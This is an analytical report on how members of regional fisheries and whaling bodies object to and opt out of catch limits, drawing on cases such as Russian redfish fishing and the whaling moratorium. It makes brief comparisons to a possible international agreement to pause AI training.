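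The remedy is hard to connect to the finding. If the members had negotiated too quickly, the obvious remedy was to negotiate again. The 2018 SPRFMO Review Panel had suggested that, in such a case, a panel could recommend an extraordinary meeting instead of setting new quotas itself. The 15 per cent rule was written to limit changes in the total and has no clear bearing on how much Russia deserved.

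The panel also applied the equivalence test more generously than in 2013. The quotas now added up to slightly more than the total, since no other member's quota had fallen. The panel accepted this because Russia often caught less than its quota, and had left 2,500 tonnes unused in 2022. It expected Russia to act if the total was in danger of being exceeded. In 2013, Russia had promised to stop at the total but still did not get a fixed quota.

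An extra 1,325 tonnes was 0.13 per cent of the limit. If all nine members whose shares fell had objected and received the same 15 per cent, the quotas would have exceeded the limit by about 10,600 tonnes, or 1.1 per cent. That excess would still have been small for a healthy stock, but the panel could no longer have assumed that one member's unused quota would cover it.

### Why the total limit survived

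All three objectors wanted a larger share, and none asked for a higher stock-wide limit. The table gives the extra fish they claimed as a percentage of the binding limit for the area the measure covered.

| Objection | Commission's quota (tonnes) | Objector's claim (tonnes) | Extra claimed, as part of the limit | Panel's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2013 | 0 | 19,944 | 5.5% | Fish only if the others seem likely to leave some |
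| Ecuador, 2018 | 1,377 | 6,500 | 1.0% | No increase |
| Russia, 2023 | 32,649 | 35,452 | 0.3% | Up to 33,974 tonnes |

Because the objectors accepted the total catch limit, the panels could look for a solution within it. They had catch reports showing how much of the limit remained, and they could adjust one member's quota by a few thousand tonnes without much effect on the stock. No panel has had to decide what alternative measure would be equivalent to a total that the objector rejects. The claims may also have been modest because of the review, since a state that expects to defend its alternative measure before a panel has good reason not to ask for too much.

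In 2023 the members raised the total catch limit by 20 per cent, which put it 45,000 tonnes above the limit the scientists had recommended. That excess was 16 times the extra quota Russia claimed. The scientists estimated that the stock had a better than 98 per cent chance of staying at a productive level in 2028 under either the recommended increase or the larger one. No panel reviewed the members' decision, because Russia had not objected to the total.

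### Most of the season passed before a ruling

The panels worked quickly, but a ruling still took four to five months from the adoption of the measure.

| Step | Russia, 2013 | Ecuador, 2018 | Russia, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts the measure | 1 February | 3 February | 17 February |
| Member objects | 19 April | 28 March | 10 April |
| Panel forms | 21 May | 25 April | 17 May |
| Panel reports | 5 July | 5 June | 1 July |
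| Total time | 154 days | 122 days | 134 days |

The panels took 41 to 45 days. Choosing the panellists took about another month in each case, and the objection period accounted for the rest of the time. The commission would therefore save more time by appointing a standing panel in advance than by shortening the panel's deadline.

Fishing continued while the panels reviewed the objections. By the hearing on 1 July 2013, Chile, which held more than two-thirds of the quota, was within days of reaching its limit. By the hearing on 26 June 2023, boats had caught about 67 per cent of that year's stock-wide limit. This restricted the panels' options, because they could not take back fish that other members had already caught in reliance on their quotas. An agreement to stop AI training would have a similar problem if an objector could keep training during the review, since it might finish a run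 before the panel reported.

### The recovery, and a larger gap in the rules

The stock recovered despite the objections. Scientists reported in 2017 that it was nearly rebuilt for the first time since the 1980s. By 2022 they estimated it was well above the level that can support the largest sustainable catch. The stock-wide catch limit rose from 438,000 tonnes in 2013 to 1,080,000 in 2023.

The 2018 panel gave much of the credit to the members' willingness to cut their catches and then raise them cautiously. Natural variation in how many young fish survive each year may also have helped. But the members largely kept to the binding limits. Between 2013 and 2022, the reported catch in the area the limits covered exceeded them only once, by about 1 per cent in 2014.

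The stock-wide limit fared worse, as the figures from the 2023 SPRFMO Review Panel show.

| Year | Binding limit (tonnes) | Catch in the area it covered (tonnes) | Stock-wide limit (tonnes) | Stock-wide catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 517,582 | 468,860 | 576,000 | 527,239 |
| 2019 | 531,061 | 495,757 | 591,000 | 635,568 |
| 2020 | 618,001 | 561,742 | 680,000 | 720,622 |
| 2021 | 710,702 | 681,717 | 782,000 | 805,345 |
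| 2022 | 817,943 | 799,425 | 900,000 | 959,028 |

From 2019 to 2022, the total catch exceeded the stock-wide limit by 3 to 8 per cent each year, although members stayed within the binding limit. At the 2023 meeting, some members blamed Peru's catches. Peru belongs to the organisation and has a high-seas quota, but it has never agreed to apply the jack mackerel measure in its own waters. In 2022 the commission had set aside 82,057 tonnes for catches outside the binding limit, but those catches reached 159,603 tonnes.

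Catches that year exceeded the stock-wide limit by 59,028 tonnes, about 21 times the extra quota Russia claimed in 2023. The convention lets a coastal state decide whether the commission's limits apply in its waters, so Peru did not have to object, offer an equivalent measure or defend its catches before a panel.

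## What happens when many members object at once?

In the South Pacific, an objection can exempt only the member that makes it. In five other regional fisheries bodies, enough objections cancel a measure for everyone, including the members that accepted it. Schatz calls this nullification. It had never happened in any regional fisheries body before August 2023, when members of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission cancelled a measure on floating devices that attract fish.

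### How many objections cancel a measure

The table uses Schatz's membership figures. Its last column shows how many votes would have blocked the measure at the meeting if every member had voted.

| Body | Members | Threshold for nullification | Objections needed | Votes needed to block adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean tuna | 30 | More than one third of members | 11 | 11 |
| Mediterranean | 23 | More than one third of members | 8 | 8 |
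| Northwest Atlantic | 13 | Majority of members | 7 | 5 |
| Atlantic tunas | 52 | Majority of members | 27 | 18, or 26 if a simple majority is enough to adopt |
| Northeast Atlantic | 6 | Three members | 3 | 3 |

Nullification can raise the lawful catch abruptly. In the invented five-member body, objections by B and C raised it from 50,000 to 63,200 tonnes. Suppose that E, the smallest member with 6 per cent of the quota, also objects. E's own quota rises by 1,800 tonnes, which would bring the total to 65,000. But three objections are a majority of five, so the new limit no longer binds A and D either, and the lawful catch returns to 80,000 tonnes, its level before the cut.

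The idea probably comes from the first Northeast Atlantic treaty, which fourteen states signed in 1959. Under that treaty, three objections could cancel a measure, and one was enough to cancel a total allowable catch. The general threshold is still three, although the commission has shrunk to six members, partly because the European Union took over the seats of several states. Schatz finds a fixed number absurd because three objectors can be a small minority or half the membership. The current treaty also lets a coastal state that agreed to apply a measure in its own waters withdraw that agreement later, which ends the measure for every member 90 days after the state gives notice.

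Members that still want a cancelled measure may agree to apply it among themselves. Schatz argues that such an agreement would be a separate treaty, so the regional body's compliance procedures would probably not cover it. He knows of no such agreement.

### Counting members instead of voters

The Indian Ocean commission adopts measures by two thirds of the members present and voting, so the number of votes needed depends on attendance. But a measure loses its force only if more than a third of all members object, regardless of how many attended.

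| Members voting, out of 30 | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block | Objections needed to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| 23 | 16 | 8 | 11 |
| 18 | 12 | 7 | 11 |

If every member votes, it takes as many opponents to block a measure as it takes objectors to cancel it later. If only 18 vote, six opponents are too few to block the measure, and to cancel it they need five more objectors from among the members that stayed away, abstained or voted yes.

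Low attendance therefore makes it harder for the losing side to cancel a measure without help. But it lets 12 members adopt a measure for all 30, and 11 of the absent members can then cancel it without having taken part in the debate.

### The vote on drifting devices

A drifting fish-aggregating device is a raft with long ropes or old netting hanging beneath it. Fish gather around floating objects. A modern device has a satellite positioning unit and a fish-finder, so a ship can tell from far away where the raft is and roughly how many fish are under it. Purse seiners, which encircle a school with a net, then go straight to the rafts with the most fish. Supply vessels deploy and maintain the devices.

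The devices also attract young tuna and other species, and sharks and turtles die entangled in them. An analysis of more than 80,000 device tracks in the Indian and Atlantic oceans, reported by SeafoodSource, found that over 40 per cent of devices eventually drifted away from the fishing grounds. Lost devices can damage coral reefs and litter beaches. IPNLF's *Joint NGO statement on a drifting FAD closure in the Indian Ocean* (2026) cited an estimate that fishing around the devices catches 100,000 silky sharks a year. IPNLF promotes pole-and-line fishing, which competes with purse seining, so it is not a neutral source.

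The Indian Ocean commission took up the question at a special session in Mombasa in February 2023. A vote on tuna measures in 2021 had failed because of procedural irregularities. The new proposal, Resolution 23/02, had these main parts:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Number of devices with tracking equipment | From 300 per ship to 250 in January 2024 and 200 in January 2026 |
| Closed period | 72 days in which ships could not put out, fish on or maintain the devices |
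| Identification | A register with a unique number for each device |
| Supply vessels | No more than one for each member from July 2024 |
| Planning | National plans to reduce catches of young tuna and the loss of devices |

Members of this commission usually look for consensus, because any member that loses a vote can opt out. This time they voted by secret ballot, and the measure passed 16 to 7, with one abstention. It needed two thirds of the 23 votes cast for or against, which meant at least 16, so it would have failed if one supporter had voted no.

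### Eleven objections

Thirteen members objected at some point. Somalia and Yemen withdrew their objections before the deadline, which left eleven: Comoros, the European Union, France (for its overseas territories), Kenya, Mauritius, Oman, the Philippines, Seychelles, South Korea, Tanzania and Thailand.

Eleven objections were the fewest that could cancel the measure. If one more member had withdrawn its objection, the remaining ten would have been exactly a third of the membership, and the measure would have bound the other twenty members.

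Because the ballot was secret, we can't tell which objectors voted for the measure. But only seven members voted against it, so at least four of the eleven objectors must have voted yes, abstained or not taken part.

The European Union, Seychelles, Mauritius and South Korea had the main purse-seine fleets among the objectors. Schatz points out that only a few members had ships that used these devices, and that their objections alone would have removed most of the measure's practical effect. But cancelling the measure also required objections from members whose fleets it did not affect. Schatz does not explain why those members objected.

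Nullification therefore changed the number of devices at sea less than it might seem. If the threshold had been higher, the largest users would still have been exempt. The rules would have bound the other nineteen members, most of which had no occasion to break them, and would have covered any purse seiner those members licensed later.

It was also unclear whether a cancelled measure could take effect again. The secretariat's 2024 review stated that there were "currently" 11 objections, which suggested the number could still fall. If it could, one government might have revived the measure for most of the others years later by withdrawing its objection. Schatz considers this absurd and argues that nullification is permanent. His view fits the Northeast Atlantic treaty, under which members cannot withdraw their objections once those objections have cancelled a measure, but the Indian Ocean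 treaty does not settle the question.

### What replaced the measure

The 2019 rules on the devices stayed in force until 2024, when the commission adopted Resolution 24/02. The new resolution included a clause expressly replacing both the 2019 rules and the cancelled 2023 measure. Schatz traces the clause to a proposal from the European Union, which apparently wanted to be sure that the 2023 measure had no legal effect.

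Only Oman objected to the new version, so the 2019 rules still bind Oman. The commission had gone from eleven objections to one, but only by adopting a weaker measure. The groups behind the IPNLF statement accepted that the 2024 resolution reduced some of the risks, but in May 2026 they were still asking for a closed period. Moosa (2026) reports in *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota* that no member proposed new restrictions on the devices at that month's meeting.

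### Six objections to the yellowfin plan

Many members can also object without reaching the threshold, as they did with the same commission's plan to rebuild the yellowfin tuna stock. In June 2021 members agreed to limit the total catch to 401,000 tonnes. Saving Seafood (2021) reported that India, Indonesia, Iran, Madagascar, Oman and Comoros announced within weeks that they would object. Six members eventually did, with Somalia in place of Comoros. The plan took effect for everyone else on 17 December 2021, according to IOTC (2025).

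The six members that objected made up about a fifth of the membership, well short of a third, but they accounted for a larger share of the fishery. Under the national limits that the commission agreed in 2026, the same six would receive 147,426 tonnes, or 34 per cent of the total. Because those limits came from a later negotiation, they are only a rough guide to catches in 2021.

The older plans from 2018 and 2019 still bound the objectors, so three sets of rules applied to one stock.

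#### Did the catch fall?

The catch did not fall to the intended level. Global Tuna Alliance, Tuna Protection Alliance and WWF's *The misuse of objections and the impact on sustainable fisheries management* (2023) estimated that, with six members outside the plan, the catch could be around 440,000 tonnes, about 10 per cent above the intended total. The three organisations were campaigning to abolish the objection procedure, but their estimate turned out to be low. Baird Maritime's *Europêche* (2026), which gives the view of the EU tuna industry, put current catches at 489,742 tonnes, 22 per cent above the total agreed in 2021.

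These totals combine objectors with members that accepted the plan, so they do not show who caught the excess, though there is some evidence about Oman. IOTC's *Resolution 26/01 on establishing interim catch limits for yellowfin tuna* gives Oman a limit of 25,000 tonnes but lets it approach that limit gradually, by trying to cut its catch by 20 per cent a year until the end of 2031. Five such cuts would reduce a catch of about 76,000 tonnes to 25,000, so Oman may have been catching as much as three times its new limit.

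Members that accepted the plan may have overfished too. The 2026 resolution requires members to make up for any catch in 2025 and 2026 above their limits under the 2019 and 2021 plans, so the negotiators apparently did not expect every member to stay within those limits.

Threats to object also delayed or blocked measures before they were adopted. The three organisations reported that India, Oman and Somalia refused in advance to accept any cuts under a revised yellowfin plan, and that members postponed the matter to another session. The sponsors of a catch rule for skipjack tuna withdrew it, mainly because some members said they would object to any cuts. The European Union dropped a proposal for inspections on the high seas after China said it would object. Lists of objections don't include these cases because members had not adopted the measures.

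#### The stock improved anyway

The 2024 assessment found that yellowfin was not overfished. ISSF's *Progress made at IOTC* (2025) called this a bright spot but welcomed the commission's request that scientists clarify the uncertainties. These included the assumptions about how many young fish join the stock and the method for making catch rates comparable across fleets and years.

These uncertainties make it hard to measure the damage from the objections. The estimate of the largest sustainable catch went from 401,000 tonnes to 349,000 and then, in the 2024 assessment, to about 421,000. The last change was 72,000 tonnes, nearly twice the excess of 39,000 that the three organisations had predicted. The stock may have withstood the extra fishing, or it may never have been in as much trouble as earlier assessments indicated. Catches in 2024 also exceeded the newest estimate, and the commission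 expects the spawning stock to shrink if that continues.

### A threshold based on catch

The commission adopted new yellowfin limits in Malé in May 2026. The total is 436,867 tonnes a year for 2027 and 2028, and it remains in place until members choose another. It is 11 per cent below current catches but about 16,000 tonnes above the scientists' recommended maximum. Mongabay's *Indian Ocean tuna regulator eases yellowfin fishing curbs amid sustainability concerns* (2026) treated the decision as a relaxation because the previous formal limit was lower.

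The members wrote a second nullification rule into the resolution. If the objectors' national limits add up to 15 per cent or more of the total, the resolution does not enter into force for anyone. Fifteen per cent is 65,530 tonnes. The treaty's own threshold still applies, and with 29 members since Eritrea left, it takes ten objections to meet it.

India and Somalia objected, as announced in two circulars, IOTC (2026) of 20 July and IOTC (2026) of 30 July. The other members then had until 18 November to object too. Oman Observer's *Oman seeks review of Indian Ocean yellowfin tuna catch limits* (2026) reported on 22 November that Oman had formally objected.

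| Objector | Limit for 2027 (tonnes) | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 25,000 | 5.7 |
| Oman | 25,000 | 5.7 |
| Somalia | 5,000 | 1.1 |
| All three | 55,000 | 12.6 |
| Threshold | 65,530 | 15.0 |

If Oman objected in time, the three together were 10,530 tonnes short of cancelling the measure. Any one of nine other members, from Mauritius to the European Union, had a limit large enough to make up the difference. Only the European Union could have cancelled the measure alone, because its limit of 73,078 tonnes is 16.7 per cent of the total.

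With only these three objections, the measure would take effect for the other members, and yellowfin would again have three plans. India would remain under the 2018 plan, Oman and Somalia would remain under the 2019 plan, and everyone else would move to the new limits.

The new resolution also makes objecting less attractive. Other members must not transfer part of their catch limits to an objector or make chartering agreements with it, and they should avoid exporting fishing vessels to it.

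Oman objected even though the members had made concessions to it. Besides the slow reduction to 25,000 tonnes, the resolution lets Oman register a second supply vessel. It also limits supply vessels for members that rejected the 2024 device rules, and Oman is the only one. An objection would free Oman from those limits too.

Japan had warned about this problem in a letter that IOTC (2026) circulated in August. Japan accepted that members have a right to object, but argued that objections after long negotiations "discourage compromise in future negotiations". The warning is plausible, because a delegation has little reason to give up tonnes of catch for an agreement if the country that receives them can still reject the rest of the deal.

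### Is nullification legitimate?

Schatz argues that the present thresholds for cancelling a measure through objections are too low. Ordinary repeal takes the same majority that adopted the measure, and he thinks cancelling it through objections should be equally hard. In a 30-member body where everyone votes, that would mean 20 objections instead of 11. At a minimum, he thinks, cancelling a measure should take at least as many members as blocking a proposal at the meeting. The Indian Ocean rule meets this minimum but falls far short of the stricter standard.

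His article grew out of a legal opinion that the Sustainable Fisheries and Communities Trust paid for in 2023, the year of the dispute over the devices. That funding is a reason to check his argument, though the thresholds are clear from the treaties.

Defenders of nullification can reply that a rule that so many governments reject would not work. It would restrict the members that accepted it while their competitors kept fishing, and might save few fish. Cancelling it at least spares those members a pointless sacrifice. Schatz recognises this as a possible purpose of nullification, but found little documentation of what the drafters intended.

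He argues that a measure's effectiveness depends on which members object. A limit on fishing devices can fail after only four objections if those members own most of the ships, and it can still work after eleven if none of the objectors uses the devices. Members that consider a measure useless can also vote to repeal it. Who objects would matter in the same way for an agreement on AI training. A few states host most of the computing capacity, so the number of objectors would be a poor guide to how much training could continue.

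The 2023 case supports Schatz on effectiveness. Most of the 19 members that had not objected had no such fleets, so nullifying the measure relieved them of very little. The case supports him less on democracy. Just over half of the commission's members, 16 of 30, voted for the measure, and 11 governments then rejected it in writing. If 16 members can bind all 30, the commission has some reason to check afterwards how much support a rule has.

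The 15 per cent clause in the yellowfin measure deals better with the problem of competitors, because it depends on the objectors' share of the catch rather than on how many members object. Members with large fisheries can accept a limit knowing that it will lapse if too much of the catch escapes it. But the clause also lets the European Union alone undo a decision of 29 members, which is harder to justify than letting eleven members out of thirty do so.

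## What happens when a member objects to a complete stop?

The objectors in the South Pacific wanted a larger share of the catch, and everyone agreed that fishing should continue. A measure that sets the catch at zero leaves no shares to adjust, so an objector either stops fishing or continues while the others stop. Russia has kept fishing for redfish in the Irminger Sea, between Iceland and Greenland, since the Northeast Atlantic commission (NEAFC) closed the fishery. The 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, an older and larger case, had four objectors. Unlike the closure of the krill fishery, neither halt bound everyone.

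### Redfish in the Irminger Sea

Beaked redfish grow slowly and mature late, so a depleted stock needs many years to recover. ICES distinguishes a shallow stock from a deep one that lives below 500 metres. It began advising a zero catch for the shallow stock in 2010 and for the deep stock in 2017, according to the Thünen Institute (2026), a German research institute.

NEAFC took four years to follow the advice on the deep stock, and Russia was not the only member that delayed it. NEAFC's *36th Annual Meeting Report* (2017) records that Iceland proposed a closure, which only Norway supported. The European Union, Denmark and Russia voted against it. The EU and Denmark then won a vote for a reduced catch, with Russia opposed and Iceland abstaining. FiskerForum reported that in 2019 Iceland again proposed a zero catch, while the EU and Denmark wanted 5,500 tonnes.

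The limit finally fell to zero for 2021. NEAFC's *Recommendation on management measures for the protection of the shallow pelagic redfish* (2022) prohibited directed fishing on both stocks until the end of 2024, and the members later extended the ban to 2027.

Russia objected to the redfish limits and has set its own quota since 2011. The table, based on ICES (2024), gives figures in tonnes. The Russian quota covers both stocks, and the other columns cover only the deep stock.

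| Year | Advised catch | NEAFC limit | Russia's own quota | Russian catch | Everyone else's catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 20,000 | 38,000 | 29,480 | 22,364 | 24,969 |
| 2012 | 20,000 | 32,000 | 29,480 | 18,377 | 14,429 |
| 2013 | 20,000 | 26,000 | 27,300 | 26,463 | 19,589 |
| 2014 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 27,300 | 15,475 | 8,280 |
| 2015 | Under 10,000 | 9,500 | 27,300 | 20,214 | 7,219 |
| 2016 | Under 10,000 | 8,500 | 27,300 | 21,619 | 7,035 |
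| 2017 | 0 | 7,500 | 27,300 | 24,355 | 5,536 |
| 2018 | 0 | 6,500 | 24,900 | 20,113 | 4,340 |
| 2019 | No advice | 6,000 | 24,900 | 21,964 | 2,439 |
| 2020 | 0 | 5,500 | 24,900 | 17,009 | 2,279 |
| 2021 | 0 | 0 | 24,900 | 21,885 | 0 |
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 24,900 | 17,242 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 24,900 | 24,253 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 24,900 | About 20,000 | 0 |

The 2024 catch is an assumption based on preliminary reports. ICES also gives the 2023 catch as 24,523 tonnes in some places, but *Deep pelagic beaked redfish Sebastes mentella*, from Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, gives the lower figure.

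Between 2011 and 2023 the catch from the deep stock fell by almost half, and the other fleets made the whole reduction. When the halt began, they gave up only their last 2,279 tonnes, about an eighth of the stock's catch in 2020. The Russian figures before and after 2021 are not strictly comparable, because ICES has since assumed that all the fish come from the deep stock. But the combined catch from both stocks was 25,440 tonnes in 2020 and 24,253 in 2023, so the halt hardly changed the total.

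The stock's prospects depended heavily on whether Russia stopped fishing too. ICES estimated that the spawning stock was at about a third of its limit reference point, the edge of safe fishing. It expected the spawning stock to grow by 20 per cent between 2025 and 2028 with no catch, but to shrink by 17 per cent if fishing continued at the 2023 rate. Even 20 per cent growth would leave the stock far below the limit, so the ban would have to last much longer than three years to rebuild it.

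### Russia's case for fishing

NEAFC does not require reasons for an objection, so Russia's have to be inferred from what its delegates and scientists have said elsewhere. They maintain that the shallow and deep redfish are one stock. A Russian working paper in ICES (2004) traced the idea of two types to Icelandic scientists in the 1990s and argued that only a single catch limit made biological sense. At the 2017 meeting, Russia said the redfish were a single stock and therefore in healthy condition, and announced a genetic study to test this.

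Scientists can reasonably dispute the number of stocks. ICES acknowledges that fish from the two layers mix, which makes its surveys harder to interpret. But treating the stocks as one does not make them healthy, and in 2017 ICES advised zero catches for both. Russia therefore also had to reject the estimates of how many fish there were.

Some recent evidence is more favourable to Russia. The 2024 survey estimated the deep stock at 423,000 tonnes, up from 154,000 in 2021, and ICES (2026) puts the shallow stock at its highest level since 2005. But ICES still considers the shallow stock too small by any standard it might adopt, and still advises no catch from the deep one. Rising estimates might justify a small fishery in a few years, but they don't justify a quota that has stayed at 24,900 tonnes since 2018 regardless of the survey results.

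The two sides now have fewer places to settle the matter. ICES suspended Russian participation in March 2022, as Howell and colleagues recount, and Russia has since left. NEAFC's members agreed in 2004 to add a dispute settlement procedure to their convention, but in 2017 a Russian objection was still keeping the amendment out of force.

### Closing the ports

The other members could not bind Russia to the ban, so they tried to make the fishing more expensive. Icelandic law denies port services to ships that fish shared stocks without an agreement that Iceland recognises, but Russian redfish trawlers had been exempt since 1999. Iceland's fisheries minister cancelled the exemption in March 2022. She gave both the unsustainable fishing and the invasion of Ukraine as reasons, according to Quentin (2022) in *Iceland turns away Russian redfish trawlers*.

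That November, NEAFC required its members to stop ships from landing Irminger Sea redfish in their ports or transferring it to other vessels in their waters. VNIRO (2022) reports that Russia opposed the change because it further restricted the Russian fleet. The Russian catch rose by about 7,000 tonnes the following year. By November 2024 the EU had concluded that the port measures were not restricting the fishery, according to the European Commission's *North East Atlantic fisheries face significant challenges* (2024).

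The next restrictions applied to ships as well as fish. *Management measures taken by the European Union* (Campbell, 2025) passed on a letter from the EU to NEAFC's members. Under the new rules, a ship that fished for these stocks after 5 March 2025 may not land any catch in EU ports or fish in EU waters, and EU vessels may not refuel it. A trawler can therefore no longer avoid the restrictions by unloading its redfish at home and returning with a different catch.

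ICES's figures end before these rules began, so they cannot show whether the Russian fleet has fished less since. NEAFC's members extended the approach to mackerel. Their 2026 measures, which took effect in August, bar their vessels from supporting Russian fishing in international waters above 1,495 tonnes, although Russia had set itself a total quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). Redfish was still in dispute that November, when the Russian delegation's main concerns at NEAFC's annual session included the Irminger Sea rules for 2027 (Sedova, 2026, *Российская делегация участвует в сессии международной комиссии по рыболовству в Северо-восточной Атлантике*).

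### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission works under a 1946 treaty that resembles the fisheries conventions. Members can change catch limits with three-quarters of the votes cast, and a member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change. On 23 July 1982, they voted to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. The proposal needed 24 votes and received 25, with seven against and five abstentions.

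Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, though Peru withdrew its objection in 1983. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had also voted no but did not object. Iceland's parliament made that decision by a margin of one vote.

The objectors complained, correctly, that the commission's scientists had not recommended stopping all commercial whaling. The moratorium covered abundant species as well as depleted ones. Norway hunts minke whales, and the commission's scientists later estimated that there were more than 100,000 of them in the northeastern Atlantic. Norway therefore had much better evidence for its objection than Russia has had for redfish.

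The members had also promised to review the halt by 1990 and consider new limits. They have never set new limits, although their scientists developed a method for calculating cautious ones. Replacing a zero limit takes another three-quarters majority, so a little over a quarter of the voting members can keep the halt in place.

### How the United States changed Japan's mind

Two American laws gave the government unusual leverage over objectors. The first, from 1971, lets the president ban fish imports from a country whose conduct "diminishes the effectiveness" of an international fishery conservation programme. The second, a 1979 law on whaling, required the government to cut a country's fishing quota in American waters by at least half once the Secretary of Commerce had certified that the country was undermining the whaling treaty. Neither law required the country to have broken the treaty,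 so a lawful objection was no defence.

The fish Japan caught off Alaska were worth far more than its whaling. In November 1984 Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988 and withdraw its objection, and the United States agreed not to certify it. Conservation groups sued because they thought the law left the secretary no choice but to certify Japan. The Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four on 30 June 1986, and Japan gave notice of its withdrawal the next day. The withdrawal took effect in stages between May 1987 and April 1988.

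The United States certified the Soviet Union in 1985 and halved its fishing quota. Soviet commercial whaling ended in 1987. Russia still has the objection but does not use it.

This leverage did not last. American boats were taking over the fisheries off Alaska, and by 1988 Japan had lost its quota there anyway. Norway had paused commercial whaling after the 1987 season under similar pressure, but its objection remained valid, so it didn't need anyone's permission to resume in 1993. The United States then certified Norway too, but President Clinton did not impose trade sanctions.

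### Three ways around the halt

Japan could also continue under the whaling treaty's research exemption, which lets each government issue permits to kill whales for research and allows the meat to be sold. Japan began research whaling in the Antarctic in the 1987/88 season, when its commercial hunt there ended, and by the mid-2000s was killing more than a thousand whales a year under permits. In 2014 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for purposes of scientific research. Japan had withdrawn its objection to the moratorium and was therefore bound by it, so the court found that Japan had breached the catch limit of zero. A halt on AI training that exempted research runs would need a way to tell research from ordinary development before a state had relied on the exemption for decades.

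Iceland had not objected to the moratorium, so it had no exemption. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, a statement that it did not accept the moratorium. The members accepted its return by 19 votes to 18, and several still reject the reservation. Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, it had in effect objected twenty years after the deadline. Any time limit on objections would have to prevent this.

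Japan stayed until June 2019, and left after the other members rejected its proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. It started hunting commercially in its own waters the day after it left, and ended its Antarctic hunt. Its catch fell from about 640 whales killed for research in 2018 to 294 killed commercially in 2023.

### What reduced the catch?

The approximate totals below leave out indigenous subsistence hunts, which the commission regulates separately. The earliest figure is too low, because Soviet fleets concealed large illegal catches for decades.

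| Period | Whales killed in a year | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | More than 60,000 | Commercial whaling, much of it under the commission's limits |
| Early 1980s | More than 10,000 | Commercial whaling under much lower limits |
| 1986/87 | About 6,000 | Objections |
| 1990 | Just over 300 | Research permits |
| 2006 | About 1,800 | Research permits and Norway's objection |
| 2023 | 825 | 507 by Norway, 294 by Japan and 24 by Iceland |

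Most of the decline in catches came before the moratorium. Whaling fleets had run out of the largest whales, vegetable and mineral oils had replaced whale oil, and countries such as Britain and the Netherlands had stopped whaling in the 1960s. The commission had also cut its catch limits through the 1970s. The 1982 vote therefore accounts for at most part of the difference between 60,000 whales and 825.

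Between 1987 and 1990, the annual catch fell from 6,000 whales to a few hundred, as the Soviet Union stopped whaling and Japan withdrew its objection. This is better evidence that the halt mattered. American pressure explains much of the fall, though the ageing Soviet fleet might have stopped soon anyway. But that pressure depended on the moratorium. Under American law, officials first had to find that a country was undermining the whaling treaty, which was much easier to argue once the treaty's catch limit was zero.

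Falling demand has done more to restrain the remaining whalers. Japanese consumption of whale meat fell from over 200,000 tonnes in 1962 to a few thousand. In 2023, Norway's whalers caught about half of the 1,000 whales their own government allowed. The only Icelandic company that hunts fin whales did not send out its boats in 2025, and blamed poor prices in Japan.

### Did the opt-outs defeat the halts?

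The member with most of the redfish fishery objected, and its catch stayed about the same. The other members' restraint probably slowed the stock's decline during the 2010s, but after 2021 they could not cut back any further.

The whaling objections failed to preserve large-scale whaling, even though Japan and the Soviet Union did most of it in 1985. Objectors differ in how much they stand to lose elsewhere. The United States could threaten a Japanese fishing industry worth many times as much as the whale hunt. NEAFC's members can close their ports to Russian trawlers, but those ships can land redfish in Russia, and sanctions over Ukraine have already reduced the trade that anyone could threaten to cut off.

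A more favourable reading is that opt-outs keep reluctant states inside an organisation, where they report their catches and remain open to persuasion. The whaling record gives this some support. Norway and Russia kept their objections and stayed, while Iceland and Japan were bound by the halt and eventually left. Norway reports its hunt to the commission and sets its quotas with a version of the scientists' method.

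Membership is less useful if it doesn't change how much a country catches. Russia has remained in NEAFC and reports its redfish catch, so ICES knows roughly how fast the stock is shrinking. Japan killed fewer whales after leaving the whaling commission than it had as a member. The commission lost its authority over a whaling state, but fewer whales were killed in the Antarctic.

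## Can objections be limited, and should they be abolished?

Port bans make objecting less attractive but leave the right to object intact. Since the 1990s, governments have also tried to narrow that right. The South Pacific body, whose panels heard the jack mackerel cases, has gone furthest. Elsewhere, the new duties on objectors are often weak, and some have not taken effect.

### What each restraint would stop

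Member B of the invented five-member body illustrates the options. The body cut B's quota from 19,200 tonnes to 12,000, and B objected so that it could keep the old quota. The examples in the last column draw on Schatz's comparison of the treaties.

| Restraint | What B could no longer do | What B could still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons | Object without explanation | Catch 19,200 tonnes | Mediterranean |
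| Limited grounds | Object simply because it wants more fish | Call the cut discriminatory, if nobody checks | Northwest Atlantic |
| Alternative measure | Reject the limit without proposing a rule of its own | Choose a generous limit, if nobody checks | Northwest Atlantic |
| Review by the commission | Judge its own objection | Try to persuade the members that outvoted it | North Pacific |
| Non-binding panel | Avoid an independent opinion, if most members want one | Ignore that opinion | Northwest Atlantic |
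| Automatic panel with legal consequences | Count on staying exempt if it loses | Fish until the panel reports | South Pacific |
| Binding dispute settlement | Lawfully ignore the judgment | Fish until a court intervenes | Parties to the Fish Stocks Agreement |

Limiting the grounds for objection would hinder B only if somebody reviewed the grounds it gave. B's quota fell by 37.5 per cent, the same as everyone else's, so a claim of discrimination would be weak.

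How much alternative measures limit an objector depends on the standard they have to meet. In the South Pacific they must be "equivalent in effect". B's old quota would add 7,200 tonnes to the total catch, so B would have to make up for that another way, perhaps by closing a nursery area. NAFO requires only that the alternative be consistent with its convention's aim of long-term conservation and sustainable use, and B could argue that 19,200 tonnes meets that test.

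In the North Pacific, the commission itself decides on the objection and the alternative, with help from outside experts. The weakness is that the members that outvoted B also judge its objection and may gain if B's boats catch less.

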